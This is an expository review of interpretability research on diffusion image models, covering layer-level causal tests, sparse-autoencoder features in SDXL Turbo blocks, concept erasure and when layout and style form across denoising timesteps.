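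The single decisive layer in the text encoder was also absent in SDXL and DeepFloyd. SDXL combines two CLIP text encoders, and DeepFloyd uses T5, a language model that can process each token using later tokens as well as earlier ones. Basu and colleagues conclude that one decisive layer occurs only when a model uses a single CLIP text encoder.

A different test changes the prompt given to some of the U-Net's layers instead of copying activations. Normally, every cross-attention layer receives the same prompt. In this test, a few adjacent cross-attention layers receive "a painting" while the rest receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh". If the Van Gogh style disappears from the image, those few layers control it.

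The researchers slide this window through the network and keep the position that lowers the CLIP score most. They look for the smallest window that brings the score below a threshold. For objects, they might replace "Snoopy" with "dog". For facts, they supply the updated answer and look for a rise in its score. For example, they supply "Joe Biden" for "the President of the United States" in a model that generates images of Donald Trump.

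| Model | U-Net layers that restore an attribute alone | Cross-attention layers that control one |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Many | 2 of 16 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Many | 3 of 16 |
| SDXL | About 5% | 3 to 5 of 70 |
| DeepFloyd | None strongly | 3, but the position depends on the prompt |

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the style window starts at layer 8 and the object window at layer 6. In SDXL, the style window starts at layer 45 and the object window at layer 15. In DeepFloyd, the style window has no fixed position. It starts at layer 12 for Van Gogh and at layer 16 for Monet.

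Within the Stable Diffusion 1.5 window, switching off 50 to 100 of the 1,280 numbers in each layer's keys and values often removed a style. Switching off more removed more of the style but also made the pictures worse, probably because the same numbers help to represent other attributes.

The search covers only sets of adjacent layers. SDXL has 54,740 possible sets of three layers, and only 68 of them are adjacent, so the search could easily miss a more effective set. The test also covers only cross-attention, so it can show where the prompt's style enters the image but not which other layers help produce that style.

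Removing a style also turned out to be harder than changing a fact. Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures from four models, before and after the prompt change, and rated the change from 1 (none) to 5 (complete):

| Rating | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| 4 or more | 38% | 62% | 87% |
| 5 | 14% | 39% | 59% |

The paper's main result is that 93% of ratings were above 1, but a rating of 2 means that most of the style remains. A small group of layers therefore strongly influences style, and the remaining layers usually preserve some of it.

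### Why the two tests give different answers

Restoring layers in a corrupted run can identify every layer that carries a style, even if the style enters the network at only one of them, which can be found by changing the prompt. Suppose a network has ten layers in a row, and the words "Van Gogh" enter only at layer 4. Layers 4 to 10 all carry the style, because each passes it to the next, so restoring any one of these seven layers in a corrupted run brings the style back. But changing the prompt at layer 4 alone is enough to remove the style.

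Heimersheim and Nanda make a similar point about language models. The activations copied from a clean run already reflect the computation of all the earlier layers, so restoring a late layer can succeed even if an earlier one did the important computation. This may be one reason so many of the layers that passed in Stable Diffusion were in the decoder.

In a diffusion model, information returns to the start of the network at every new timestep. The first self-attention layer in Stable Diffusion comes before the first cross-attention layer, so at the first timestep it has received nothing from the prompt. If the clean and corrupted runs start from the same noise, its activations at that timestep are identical in both. Any Van Gogh style that it restores must come from later timesteps, when the clean run's unfinished picture already has that style. The layer may therefore copy the style of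 the unfinished picture without storing any information about Van Gogh.

### How redundancy misleads single-layer tests

Layers can also work in parallel. Suppose layers A and B both receive the style from the prompt. They might be redundant, so that either is enough to produce it, or they might both be needed. Testing one layer at a time gives opposite impressions of these two cases:

| Test | Either layer is enough | Both layers are needed |
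|---|---|---|
| Restore A or B in a corrupted run | The style returns each time | The style never returns |
| Corrupt A or B in a clean run | The style never disappears | The style disappears each time |
| Apparent result of restoring | Two causal layers | No causal layers |
| Apparent result of corrupting | No causal layers | Two causal layers |

DeepFloyd's lack of strong causal layers could mean that several layers have to work together, as in a distributed representation. It could also mean that the restored activations were incompatible with the rest of the run. Restoring layers in pairs or larger groups would help distinguish between these explanations.

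The same reasoning applies to cross-attention in Stable Diffusion. In 2023, restoring a single cross-attention layer rarely worked, and Basu and colleagues concluded that these layers were generally not causal. In 2024, changing the prompt at two of these layers was enough to alter an attribute. Both results make sense if the two layers are necessary for the attribute but neither can produce it alone while the other 15 receive a corrupted prompt.

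The two skip connections that together set the layout in Stable Diffusion are one such combination. In language models, some components also take over when others fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original component looked much less important than it was. *Conditional Co-Ablation (2026)* describes how removing components together can reveal redundancy that removing them one at a time does not.

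*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) gives a mathematical analysis of simplified networks with linear connections, in which the output is a cubic formula of the activations at a few sites. Patching one site at a time leaves 30% of the dimensions of this set of formulas undetermined with two sites and 71% with five, so the undetermined fraction grows quickly as more layers share the work.

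Their remedy is to measure whether the effect of one site changes when another site changes. If $y(A,B)$ is the output score with both layers clean, and a prime marks a layer with replaced activations, the quantity to measure is

$$\big[y(A',B') - y(A',B)\big] - \big[y(A,B') - y(A,B)\big]$$

Let the score be 1 if the style appears and 0 if it doesn't. If either layer is enough, the result is $(0-1)-(1-1) = -1$. If both are needed, it is $(0-0)-(0-1) = 1$. If the layers contribute independently, it is 0.

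Such interactions aren't always large. For one well-studied pair of components in the language model GPT-2 small, Kadu and colleagues found that changing the first altered the second's effect by only 2.6% of its typical size in the median run. Single-site results would have been a good guide for this pair, but establishing that required the joint test.

Methods for finding the responsible weights, rather than activations, have a related problem. *Finding DoRI* (2025) examined pictures that diffusion models had memorised from their training data, and found that different methods selected inconsistent sets of weights for the same picture. The results of any one method could have suggested that the memory had a definite location.

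### Giving each layer its own prompt

Voynov, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *P+*, had already given different prompts to different cross-attention layers. They divided the 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 into those working on coarse grids and those on fine grids. When the coarse layers received "green lizard" and the fine layers "red cube", the model drew a red lizard. Exchanging the prompts produced a green cube, so the coarse layers determined the object and the fine layers its colour.

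They then measured this with 64 random pairs of prompts, such as "green bicycle, oil painting" and "red house, vector art". They gave all the layers one prompt, then switched a growing set of layers to the other, starting with the innermost and working outwards, and used CLIP to track when each attribute changed. The object changed once the coarse layers had switched. The colour changed only when the set included the outermost layers, and style changed more gradually, with some contribution from every layer.

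Voynov and colleagues write that colour "requires" the full set of layers, but their lizard example shows that the fine layers alone can determine it. The experiment always added the fine layers last, so it couldn't distinguish an attribute that needs every layer from one that needs only the last few. Adding layers in the reverse order would have settled this.

Differences between the tests may explain why style changed gradually across layers in one study, while a later one found that two or three layers control it. Basu and colleagues replaced an artist's name with the neutral phrase "a painting", so no other style competed with the artist's. Voynov and colleagues had two styles competing, so each layer that switched strengthened one and weakened the other. The word "style" also covers different things. Voynov and colleagues explain the contribution from every layer by noting that a graffiti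 style affects shapes as well as textures.

Later work on SDXL also refined an initially simple division. B-LoRA, a method for separating the content and style of a picture, associates one block with content and another with style. *UnZipLoRA* (2024) found this split too coarse, because B-LoRA failed to recover the subject's appearance without the style, and *UnZipLoRA* therefore used more blocks. *Abstract-LoRA* (2026) found that content could be divided further, since changing "woman" to "man" in the prompt for B-LoRA's content block changed the person but not the background. Each block also contains several layers, so even a clean division between blocks would not show that a single layer is responsible for an attribute.

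### Choices that the prompt leaves open

All these tests follow something the prompt specifies. But "a photo of a person" doesn't specify gender or age, so the model has to fill them in. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (April 2026), Zaleska, Popek and colleagues looked for the layers that determine such unspecified attributes. They generated pictures from vague prompts, used a separate classifier to label the people in them, and trained linear probes to predict those labels from each layer's activations at each timestep.

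In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes on the output of self-attention layers were generally more accurate than those on cross-attention layers, and accuracy was highest around the middle of the U-Net. Zaleska and colleagues suggest that the choice of attribute starts in the random noise, since the prompt contains no information about it, and that self-attention then combines weak cues from different parts of the image, such as a hairstyle and lipstick, into one consistent person.

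Probe accuracy alone would show only that the choice is readable, so they also tried to change it. A probe's weights give a direction $s$ that separates, for example, men from women. They added this direction to the activations $H$ of the two to four best self-attention layers:

$$H' = H + \alpha\,s$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and its sign sets which way the picture moves. The intervention began after the first 15 timesteps, when the probes had become clearly better than chance. To reduce bias, the researchers chose the direction at random for each batch of pictures. They measured the distance between the resulting proportions and a balanced target, so lower scores are better:

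| Attribute | No intervention | Steering after cross-attention | Steering after self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.564 | 0.365 | 0.085 |
| Age | 0.752 | 0.612 | 0.273 |
| Race | 0.558 | 0.428 | 0.298 |

With two categories and an even target, a score of 0.564 corresponds to a split of about 90 to 10, and 0.085 to about 56 to 44. For gender, the layers were the middle stage's self-attention layer and the decoder's three self-attention layers at the 16×16 grid. The bottleneck region can therefore influence a person's gender in Stable Diffusion, even though swapping the bottleneck alone hardly changed the picture.

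The advantage of self-attention layers was less clear when Zaleska and colleagues fine-tuned the layers instead of steering them. Fine-tuning self-attention layers gave a better gender score than fine-tuning cross-attention layers (0.463 against 0.535), but worse age and race scores. For age, it left the model slightly more biased than the original. The advantage may therefore depend on whether the layers are steered or fine-tuned.

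In SDXL, they tested how much the choice of layers matters. The prompt "a photo of the USA president" usually produces Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden, and they steered 100 pictures towards Obama:

| Self-attention layers steered | Success | Similarity to the original picture |
|---|---|---|
| Best 20 of 70, according to the probes | 83% | 0.893 |
| Random 20 | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

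Steering the best 20 layers is a good compromise, since steering all 70 damages the pictures. But 20 layers is more than a quarter of the total, and a random set of 20 works about half the time. A random set would include about six of the best 20 on average, which could explain some of its success. The attribute seems to be concentrated in some layers but not confined to them. Steering selected layers also worked in two transformer models.

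Zaleska and colleagues argue that changing the prompt is the wrong way to find these layers, because a model told to draw a man may work differently from one that draws a man without being told to. They trained probes to distinguish the two situations. The probes were right 57% to 89% of the time on new pictures, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the two situations use different prompts, which would alter the activations even if the model determined the person's gender in the same way.

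Their steering results also suggest that the difference is small in practice. Directions learned from vague and explicit prompts reduced gender bias almost equally, with scores of 0.089 and 0.087, though the vague prompts kept the edited pictures closer to the originals, with a similarity of 0.883 against 0.850.

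## What sparse autoencoders show about the roles of U-Net blocks

The experiments on style and objects started with an attribute and searched for the layers that control it. With a sparse autoencoder, a researcher can instead start with one block, break what it adds into features, and look at what each feature does to the picture. Surkov and colleagues did this for SDXL Turbo. They propose that one block sets the composition, another handles abstract content, a third adds local detail, and a fourth adds colour and texture. Their benchmark supports the last two roles fairly well, but it includes hardly any features from the composition block.

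### Four dictionaries

Surkov and colleagues trained each dictionary on one block's residual updates, to keep out material from earlier blocks. They chose four of the eleven blocks with cross-attention by removing each block's update in turn and looking at the resulting pictures for five prompts:

| Block | Position | Effect of removing its update |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | End of the encoder | Changes the whole composition, including the size, orientation and framing of objects |
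| mid.0 | Bottleneck | Subtle and hard to describe |
| up.0.0 | Start of the decoder | Changes local details but mostly preserves the composition |
| up.0.1 | Next block in the decoder | Removes most colours and textures |

All four blocks work on a 16×16 grid, so grid size can't explain any difference between their roles. Voynov and colleagues, by contrast, compared layers on coarse and fine grids.

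Surkov and colleagues generated images for 1.5 million captions, using one denoising step for each, which gave 384 million vectors per block. Autoencoders limited to ten of their 5,120 features per position explained between 59% (mid.0) and 74% (down.2.1) of the variance in the updates. The best versions, which can use 160 features per position, explain more. The features also work in SDXL Turbo's four-step mode and in the ordinary SDXL model, which takes many steps.

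### What the features do

To turn on feature $\rho$, the researchers add its vector to the block's update at each grid position $(i,j)$:

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + A_{ij}\,\mathbf f_\rho$$

The numbers $A_{ij}$ set where the feature appears and how strongly. In SDXL, which uses classifier-free guidance, adding a tiger-stripe feature to both the pass with the prompt and the pass without it had no visible effect, because the two additions work against each other. Adding the feature to the first pass and subtracting it from the second worked best.

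Surkov and colleagues examined the nine most active features in each block for one prompt, about a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue. In down.2.1, several features matched phrases in the prompt. Turning one off removed the strings of lights, and turning another off removed the umbrellas. Features in up.0.0 covered small parts such as suit buttons, collars and an animal's lower jaw, and they seemed to work only where they fit the rest of the picture. Those in up.0.1 controlled lighting, shadow and hair texture. Many mid.0 features responded to a position, such as the left part of a face or the border of the image, and changing them had little effect.

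Surkov and colleagues then measured these differences over many features. They made each feature stronger and recorded how much the pixels changed inside and outside the area where it was active. They also turned features on with an empty prompt and used CLIP to score how closely the resulting images matched the word "texture". Finally, they measured how much the colours varied within the areas where a feature was active.

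| Block | Change inside the active area | Change outside it | Texture score | Colour variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 129 | 106 | 0.16 | 86 |
| mid.0 | 60 | 30 | 0.14 | 85 |
| up.0.0 | 89 | 37 | 0.18 | 86 |
| up.0.1 | 99 | 35 | 0.20 | 74 |

The changes are summed over the three colour channels, so the largest possible value is 765. The paper's caption gives the inside and outside values in the opposite order, but its text matches only the order used here. Features in down.2.1 affect the whole picture almost evenly, while those in the two decoder blocks mostly affect the area where they are active. The up.0.1 features also respond to the most consistent colours and produce the most texture-like pictures. Their texture score is higher than the 0.18 for photographs of real textures, although even random images score 0.13.

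However, "composition" describes down.2.1 only loosely. Surkov and colleagues asked GPT-4o to caption the block's features. The published sample of captions includes eyewear, sneakers, indoor plants, luxury kitchens and knitting yarn. Most name a kind of object or scene, and few describe how things are arranged. Other features in the block produce a cartoon or anime look, which most people would call style. The block seems to affect what is in the picture and how it is drawn, as well as where things go.

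### Moving features from one picture to another

To compare the blocks on a common task, Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark called RIEBench. It uses pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, taken from an existing collection of image edits. In one example, the donor prompt describes a cute little pig with big eyes, and the host prompt describes a bunny in the same words. The test works like this:

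1. Generate both pictures from the same starting noise and save the activations.
2. Outline the pig and the bunny with a segmentation network, which finds the pixels that belong to a named object.
3. Average each feature's activation inside the outlines, and rank the features by how much more prominent they are in the donor.
4. Generate the host picture again, adding the top-ranked features where the pig was and subtracting the features most typical of the bunny from the bunny's area.
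5. Measure how much the picture has changed from the original host and how well it matches the donor prompt.

LPIPS measures change by using a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches the prompt. A good edit makes the animal more pig-like without changing much else.

The ranking in the third step uses the difference between a feature's share of the activity in the two runs:

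$$\gamma_\rho = \frac{s_\rho^{\text{donor}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{donor}}} - \frac{s_\rho^{\text{host}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{host}}}$$

Here $s_\rho$ is the feature's average activation inside the outline. The researchers rank the features from all four blocks together by score and transfer a chosen number from the top.

The benchmark covers nine kinds of edit, and the details vary by kind. To delete an object, for example, the researchers subtract its features and add those of its surroundings. To change the style, they use the whole picture instead of an outline. They inspected the first 50 pairs of each kind by hand and kept only those where both pictures showed the right things and the outlines were accurate. This left 296 pairs, ranging from 20 for pose changes to 47 for style changes.

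For the same amount of change to the picture, transferring SAE features matched the prompt better than transferring individual neurons in every category except deletion. In deletions, the object often reappeared elsewhere.

Surkov and colleagues also tried a simpler method that transfers each block's entire update inside the outlines, without a dictionary. They call this method "highly effective", but report that SAE features outperform it too, except for deletions. As they transferred more features at normal strength, the results approached those of the simpler method. The dictionary therefore allows smaller and more selective edits, but much of the benchmark's success comes from transferring the right block updates to the right place.

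### Why the composition block hardly appears

Surkov and colleagues counted how often the selected features came from each block. Most features selected for changes of colour, material, background and style came from up.0.1. Most of those selected for adding, deleting or changing an object, or for changing content or pose, came from up.0.0. Few came from mid.0, as expected. Few came from down.2.1, which surprised the researchers because its features had strong effects when they edited images by hand.

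One explanation is that comparing paired prompts hides features for composition. The pig and the bunny start from the same noise and their prompts are almost identical, so they probably have a similar size, position and framing. If a feature for "one animal in the centre" has 20% of the activity in both runs, its score is zero, however much it affects the image.

This explanation is incomplete, because some pairs differ in arrangement. In one pose edit, a cartoon dog lies on the ground in one picture and jumps in the other. The features selected for pose edits still came mainly from up.0.0. But there were only 20 such pairs, and the shared noise may have kept the rest of the scene in place.

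The ranking is another possible cause. As written, the formula divides each activation by the total for a single dictionary, so the result depends on how many features a block spreads its activity across. Suppose the pig and the bunny activate completely different features in both of two blocks. In the first block, each animal activates two features equally, so the pig's two features score 0.5 each. In the second, each animal activates ten equally, so the pig's ten features score 0.1 each. If the researchers transfer two features, both come from the first block, but if they transfer twelve, ten come from the second. Which block supplies more features therefore depends on how many the researchers transfer, although both blocks distinguish the animals perfectly.

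The scores also measure how active a feature is, which can differ from how much it affects the picture. Surkov and colleagues replaced each block's update with its ten-feature reconstruction and compared the new picture with the original. The dictionary for down.2.1 was the most accurate of the four, yet its errors changed the picture most, with an LPIPS distance of 0.26 compared with 0.15 to 0.16 for the others. A few features from down.2.1 could therefore affect the picture more than many from up.0.1.

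Two later studies used similar scores and gave down.2.1 a much larger role. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) set out to remove unwanted concepts from SDXL Turbo. They reused the dictionaries of Surkov and colleagues, scored the features on prompts with and without a concept, and picked the block with the single highest-scoring feature. They averaged over whole pictures without outlining the object.

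Their method selected down.2.1 for nudity, churches and parachutes, and up.0.1 for the style of Van Gogh. The prompts for churches and parachutes weren't paired, so the pictures with and without the object could differ in many other ways. But the nudity prompts were paired and down.2.1 still came first, so pairing alone doesn't keep the method from selecting that block.

Xiahou and colleagues then retrained only the selected block to imitate its own output with the concept's features suppressed. These are the proportions of four-step pictures in which a classifier no longer detected the concept:

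| Concept | Block retrained | Features selected | Original model | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | down.2.1 | 2 | 12% | 98% |
| Church | down.2.1 | 8 | 1% | 70% |
| Parachute | down.2.1 | 9 | 2% | 46% |
| Van Gogh | up.0.1 | 2 | 8% | 62% |

Changing down.2.1 alone can thus remove an object from most pictures, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this block handles only the arrangement. Some concepts also take more features to remove than others. Suppressing one feature removed nudity, but suppressing any one of the five most active church features did not remove the church. Xiahou and colleagues suggest that a church has several visual parts, such as spires and walls, each with its own features. They did not retrain the other blocks for comparison, so the results don't show that the selected block was the best choice.

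Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary of 10,240 features for the same four blocks in SDXL, so they did not have to compare separate dictionaries. They first divided each block's updates by their typical size so that blocks with large updates would not dominate. For most of the concepts they tested, down.2.1 contributed the largest share of the relevant activity, though its share fell as denoising went on. Their training also penalises differences between the middle block's average feature activations and those of the other blocks, which may account for some of the similarity between blocks. The shares still measure activity rather than effects on the picture.

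Lei and Yao also found style much harder to remove than objects. When they suppressed 50 features per block instead of 10, styles such as cyberpunk and watercolour weakened but did not fully disappear. The same method worked better on the prompts they had used to find the features, so part of the difficulty is identifying the right features for a new picture. When they removed a green truck, the green spread into the background, which suggests that the features partly separate an object from its colour.

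These studies test a different kind of edit from RIEBench. Turning a bunny into a pig keeps an animal in the same place and mostly changes details such as the ears and snout, which up.0.0 is well suited to changing. Removing a church changes whether the picture has a large building. Features in down.2.1 may matter more for whether an object is present, and those in up.0.0 for the details that distinguish it from similar objects. This would reconcile the results, but nobody has yet run both kinds of edit with the same ranking.

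Researchers could compare the blocks more directly by skipping the ranking and transferring the entire update of one block at a time, using pairs of pictures with different noise and arrangements. They could then measure separately how far the layout, objects and colours move towards those of the donor picture.

### Evidence from outside the dictionaries

In *InstantStyle*, Wang, Spinelli and colleagues (2024) had already identified the composition and style blocks in SDXL without sparse autoencoders. They supplied features from a reference picture to one attention block at a time. The block that Surkov and colleagues call down.2.1 transferred the spatial layout, and up.0.1 transferred the colour, material and atmosphere. Surkov and colleagues acknowledge that users of the model already knew these two roles. They add a detailed account of the features within the blocks and a role for up.0.0.

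Wang and colleagues judged the effects by eye, but their findings agree with the dictionary results, which makes it less likely that the roles are an artifact of either method. They also point out that layout can be part of a style, so whether down.2.1 counts as a style block depends partly on how style is defined.

The down.2.1 block strongly affects layout, but other blocks also carry layout information. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) could read the layout from every block they tested.

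The bottleneck may still carry a lot of information even though mid.0 has a weak effect. The down.2.1 block comes just before mid.0, so whatever it adds about the scene still passes through the bottleneck. The same reasoning applies to Kim and colleagues' deletion of Stable Diffusion's middle stage.

Seven blocks have no dictionaries, which is a larger gap. Surkov and colleagues excluded them because removing any one of them had less visible effect, but this test misses blocks that can compensate for one another. The test also used only five prompts. *DuoLoRA* (2025) reports that scaling down SDXL's layers on finer grids weakens an image's style, while scaling down those on coarser grids weakens its content. The finer layers include some that Surkov and colleagues left out, so up.0.1 is probably not the only block that contributes to style.

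### Pictures that activate one feature

The images that most activate a feature can suggest what it represents, but they often have several things in common. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, instead created a picture to activate each feature as strongly as possible. They used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on pictures in 50 styles, and an existing dictionary for one decoder block, up1.1.

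They start with a compressed image $z$ and adjust its values, leaving the network's weights unchanged, to maximise

$$f_i\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\; t\right) - R(z)$$

The function $f_i$ gives the activation of feature $i$ at timestep $t$. The penalty $R$ discourages values that the autoencoder's decoder rarely receives, because they produce badly exposed pictures. Adding noise gives the denoiser the kind of mixture it was trained on at that timestep, though this helped with only some features. After 100 adjustments, the researchers decode $z$ into a picture.

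The resulting pictures suggest that this one block has features of very different kinds:

| Kind of feature | Examples |
|---|---|
| Composition | Diagonal arrangement, inward perspective |
| Whole figure | Human figure |
| Object or part of one | Roses, cables |
| Texture | Foam on a waterfall |

Individual activations from the same block gave less coherent results than the dictionary's features. One produced a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and feathers. Near the start of the network, individual activations were clear enough without a dictionary. They responded to simple geometric patterns and colours, much like the first layers of an image classifier.

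In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the up1.1 block has features that respond to layout, objects and texture, so strict specialisation is unlikely in that model. This doesn't contradict the block roles in SDXL Turbo, where a block could have a few features of every kind and still mainly affect one aspect of the picture. Szokalski and Modrzejewski applied a dictionary to only one block and judged the pictures by eye, so their results don't show whether composition features are more common in up1.1 than in other blocks.

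The method also depends on its starting picture, which Szokalski and Modrzejewski made by adding the same feature during ordinary generation. Without this picture, the procedure produced only noise. The finished pictures can activate features far more strongly than real use does. The diagonal feature reached 10.6, compared with a usual maximum of 3 to 4.

The diagonal feature responds to diagonal arrangements, but adding it during generation produced grey-beige strokes with no consistent diagonal. A decoder block could have many such features because it receives a layout that other blocks have already set. What activates a block's features therefore doesn't reliably show which parts of the picture the block controls.

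## How the work is divided across timesteps

SDXL Turbo can generate an image in a single step, so the roles its blocks appear to have are roles within that step. Most diffusion models run the denoiser dozens of times, and the same block could do different work each time. Several kinds of experiment suggest that the layout is settled early in the run and fine texture comes last, but their results differ on when style is introduced. It is also unclear whether the denoiser uses the same features throughout, as one would expect of a compact representation, or replaces them along the way.

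### Adding noise to a picture and removing it again

In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024), Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart measured how much of an image survives at each noise level. They added noise to ImageNet photographs up to a chosen timestep, had a diffusion model denoise them, and compared the results with the originals. The model received no class label, so if it turned a noisy leopard back into a leopard, the noisy image must still have contained enough information to determine the class.

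With a little noise, only details changed, such as a leopard's eyes. Near the middle of the 1,000 timesteps, the image's class suddenly changed. With still more noise, the model often built the new object from parts of the old one. A leopard became a butterfly with the same colours and black spots, and a sofa's armrests took the shape of a car's headlights.

To quantify this, Sclocchi and colleagues passed 10,000 photographs and their regenerated versions through ConvNeXt, a standard image classifier, and compared its activations. The similarity in the classifier's final output dropped sharply around the midpoint. In its first layers, which respond to local patterns, the similarity declined smoothly, and just past the midpoint it was higher than in any later layer. The researchers disagree with Ho and colleagues, who had reported that heavy noise preserves only large-scale features. Generation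 can settle some local features before the class, so it does not run strictly from coarse to fine.

They attribute this to the hierarchical structure of pictures. An animal has a head and paws, the head has eyes and ears, and those consist of edges. In their mathematical model, each feature produces a fixed number of features at the level below, and an ideal denoiser starts from the noisy bottom level and infers each level above it, up to the class.

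A simpler example shows why the class can disappear so abruptly. Suppose every feature has three parts, and the denoiser can identify the feature if it can identify at least two of them. If it can identify a fraction $q$ of the features at one level, the fraction at the next level up is

$$q' = 3q^2 - 2q^3$$

If $q$ is 60% at the bottom level, it rises to 65%, 72%, 80%, 90% and 97% over the next five levels. If it is 40% at the bottom, it falls to 35%, 28%, 20%, 10% and 3%. A moderate increase in noise that lowers $q$ by only 20 percentage points at the bottom therefore takes the top level from almost certain to almost lost. Favero (2025) reports in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* that the predicted transition also appears in language.

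None of this shows how the denoiser divides its work. ConvNeXt is a separate network, so the contrast between its first and last layers is not evidence about the denoiser's layers. The theory describes an ideal denoiser with no particular architecture. If the theory is right, the transition comes from the structure of images, and any accurate denoiser should show it, whether or not it has a compact representation.

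### Switching the prompt partway through

In *ProSpect*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023) divided Stable Diffusion's 1,000 steps into ten stages and gave each stage its own version of the prompt. Adding "yarn" to the prompt for a sphere during the first 200 steps changed the layout and colours of the background, but the sphere looked the same. Adding it during the last 200 made the sphere's surface woollen. They conclude that layout forms first, then content, then material and style.

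Agarwal, Karanam and colleagues (2023), in *An Image is Worth Multiple Words*, varied the prompt across both timesteps and cross-attention layers. In one example, the layers on the coarsest grids received "cow" in the first and last stages and "cat" in between, and the picture showed a cat. From such conflicts they worked out when and where the prompt sets each attribute:

| Attribute | Part of the run | Cross-attention layers |
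|---|---|---|
| Layout | First 20% | Coarse grids |
| Colour and style | First 40% | Intermediate grids |
| Object | From 20% to 80% | Coarse grids |

The last 20% of the run and the layers on the finest grid had no effect on any of these attributes. The result for the finest grid conflicts with the experiment by Voynov and colleagues, in which colour changed only after the outermost layers had switched prompts.

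The two studies also disagree about when style enters, with one placing it late and the other early. Some of the example pictures from Zhang and colleagues suggest why. When they removed the artist's name from the first half of the run, a Picasso lost its style, but a Monet kept its style and changed its content. When they removed the name from steps 500 to 800, the Picasso hardly changed, but the Monet lost its brushstrokes. Picasso's style alters shapes, so the model has to set it along with the layout, while Monet's depends more on texture. Style may not enter at a single time. Both studies base their timing on example pictures, so the exact boundaries between stages are uncertain.

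### Reading the layout at the first step

Prompt switching shows when the text matters, but not what the layers represent at each step. Tinaz and colleagues trained separate sparse autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 1.4 at the first, middle and last of 50 steps, using the residual updates of a late encoder block, the bottleneck block and an early decoder block. Training separately at each step avoids assuming that features persist, but it also makes a feature hard to follow over time, because a feature in one autoencoder has no fixed counterpart in another.

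To label the features automatically, the researchers generated pictures for 40,000 captions and used other networks to name and outline the objects in them. If a feature's active area matched an object's outline closely enough, they gave the feature that object's name. To predict where a church would appear in a new picture, they looked up the labels of the most active features at each grid position and marked the positions whose labels were close in meaning to "church".

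They scored each prediction by intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area that the predicted and actual regions share by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

At the first step, the bottleneck's features reached an intersection over union (IoU) of about 0.26, averaged over the objects in 5,000 test prompts, when the model's estimate of the clean image still showed nothing recognisable. For comparison, two regions that each cover 25 grid positions and share 10 have an IoU of 10/40 = 0.25.

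The score improved little after the middle of the run, partly because the ground-truth outlines were often less accurate than the late predictions. The features also became more specific. By the last step, the region for "church" left out the doors and windows, which probably had features of their own.

All three blocks gave usable predictions at every timestep tested, so each contains information about the layout, even at the first step. The decoder block was the most accurate and the bottleneck the least, probably because the bottleneck's grid is 8×8 and the others are 16×16.

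An IoU of 0.26 is hard to judge without a baseline. Prominent objects are often near the centre, so a guess that ignored the activations would also overlap with some of them. With DDIM, the starting noise and the prompt determine the whole picture, so a powerful enough predictor could in principle find everything at the first step. The result is notable because a simple lookup of feature labels already recovers a rough layout. Other attributes take longer to become readable. Zaleska and colleagues' probes for a person's unspecified gender were clearly better than chance only after the first 15 timesteps.

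### Moving objects early and changing styles midway

Tinaz and colleagues then tested whether changing the features changes the picture. They edited the bottleneck during the first 40% of the run (early), the next 40% (middle) or the last 20% (late). To move an object into one quarter of the picture, they added the object's feature vectors there and subtracted them elsewhere:

$$\tilde\Delta_{ij} = \begin{cases}\Delta_{ij} + \beta\sum_{c}\mathbf f_c & \text{inside the chosen quarter}\\[2pt] \Delta_{ij} - \sum_{c}\mathbf f_c & \text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

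Here $\Delta_{ij}$ is the block's residual update at one grid position, the sum covers all features labelled with the object, and $\beta$ sets the strength. To change the style, they added a single feature's vector at every position.

A layout edit succeeded if the object's centre ended up in the chosen quarter, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. A style edit succeeded if it brought the picture at all closer to the target concept, according to CLIP. LPIPS measures how much the style edit changed the picture overall:

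| Stage | Layout edits that succeeded | Style edits that succeeded | Change from style edits (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

Style edits at early timesteps rearranged the whole picture without giving it the intended style. Edits at middle timesteps produced a cartoon look or a sandy texture and left the objects where they were. Edits at late timesteps made only small changes to texture. The paper's running text swaps the early and late success rates for style, so the figures here follow its detailed results.

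The layout percentages are hard to compare directly because the edits differed in strength. The early edits had a strength setting of 4,000, compared with 400 midway and 1,000 late. Stronger edits later in the run might also have moved objects, although the midway edits were already distorting the pictures.

The style test also favours the middle stage, because the researchers chose the style features by inspecting the midpoint's dictionary and then took the features with the most similar labels at the other two times. A random edit to the picture would move it towards the target about half the time, so 69% and 78% are not high. One of the three "styles" was sea and sand, which is closer to scenery.

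Tinaz and colleagues think the early edits had to be so strong because information bypasses them through the skip connections and the unprompted guidance pass. This fits the weak effect of swapping the bottleneck in Stable Diffusion. A strong enough edit at the bottleneck can move a dog to the top left, but that doesn't show that the bottleneck normally determines the dog's position.

### Why readable is not the same as decisive

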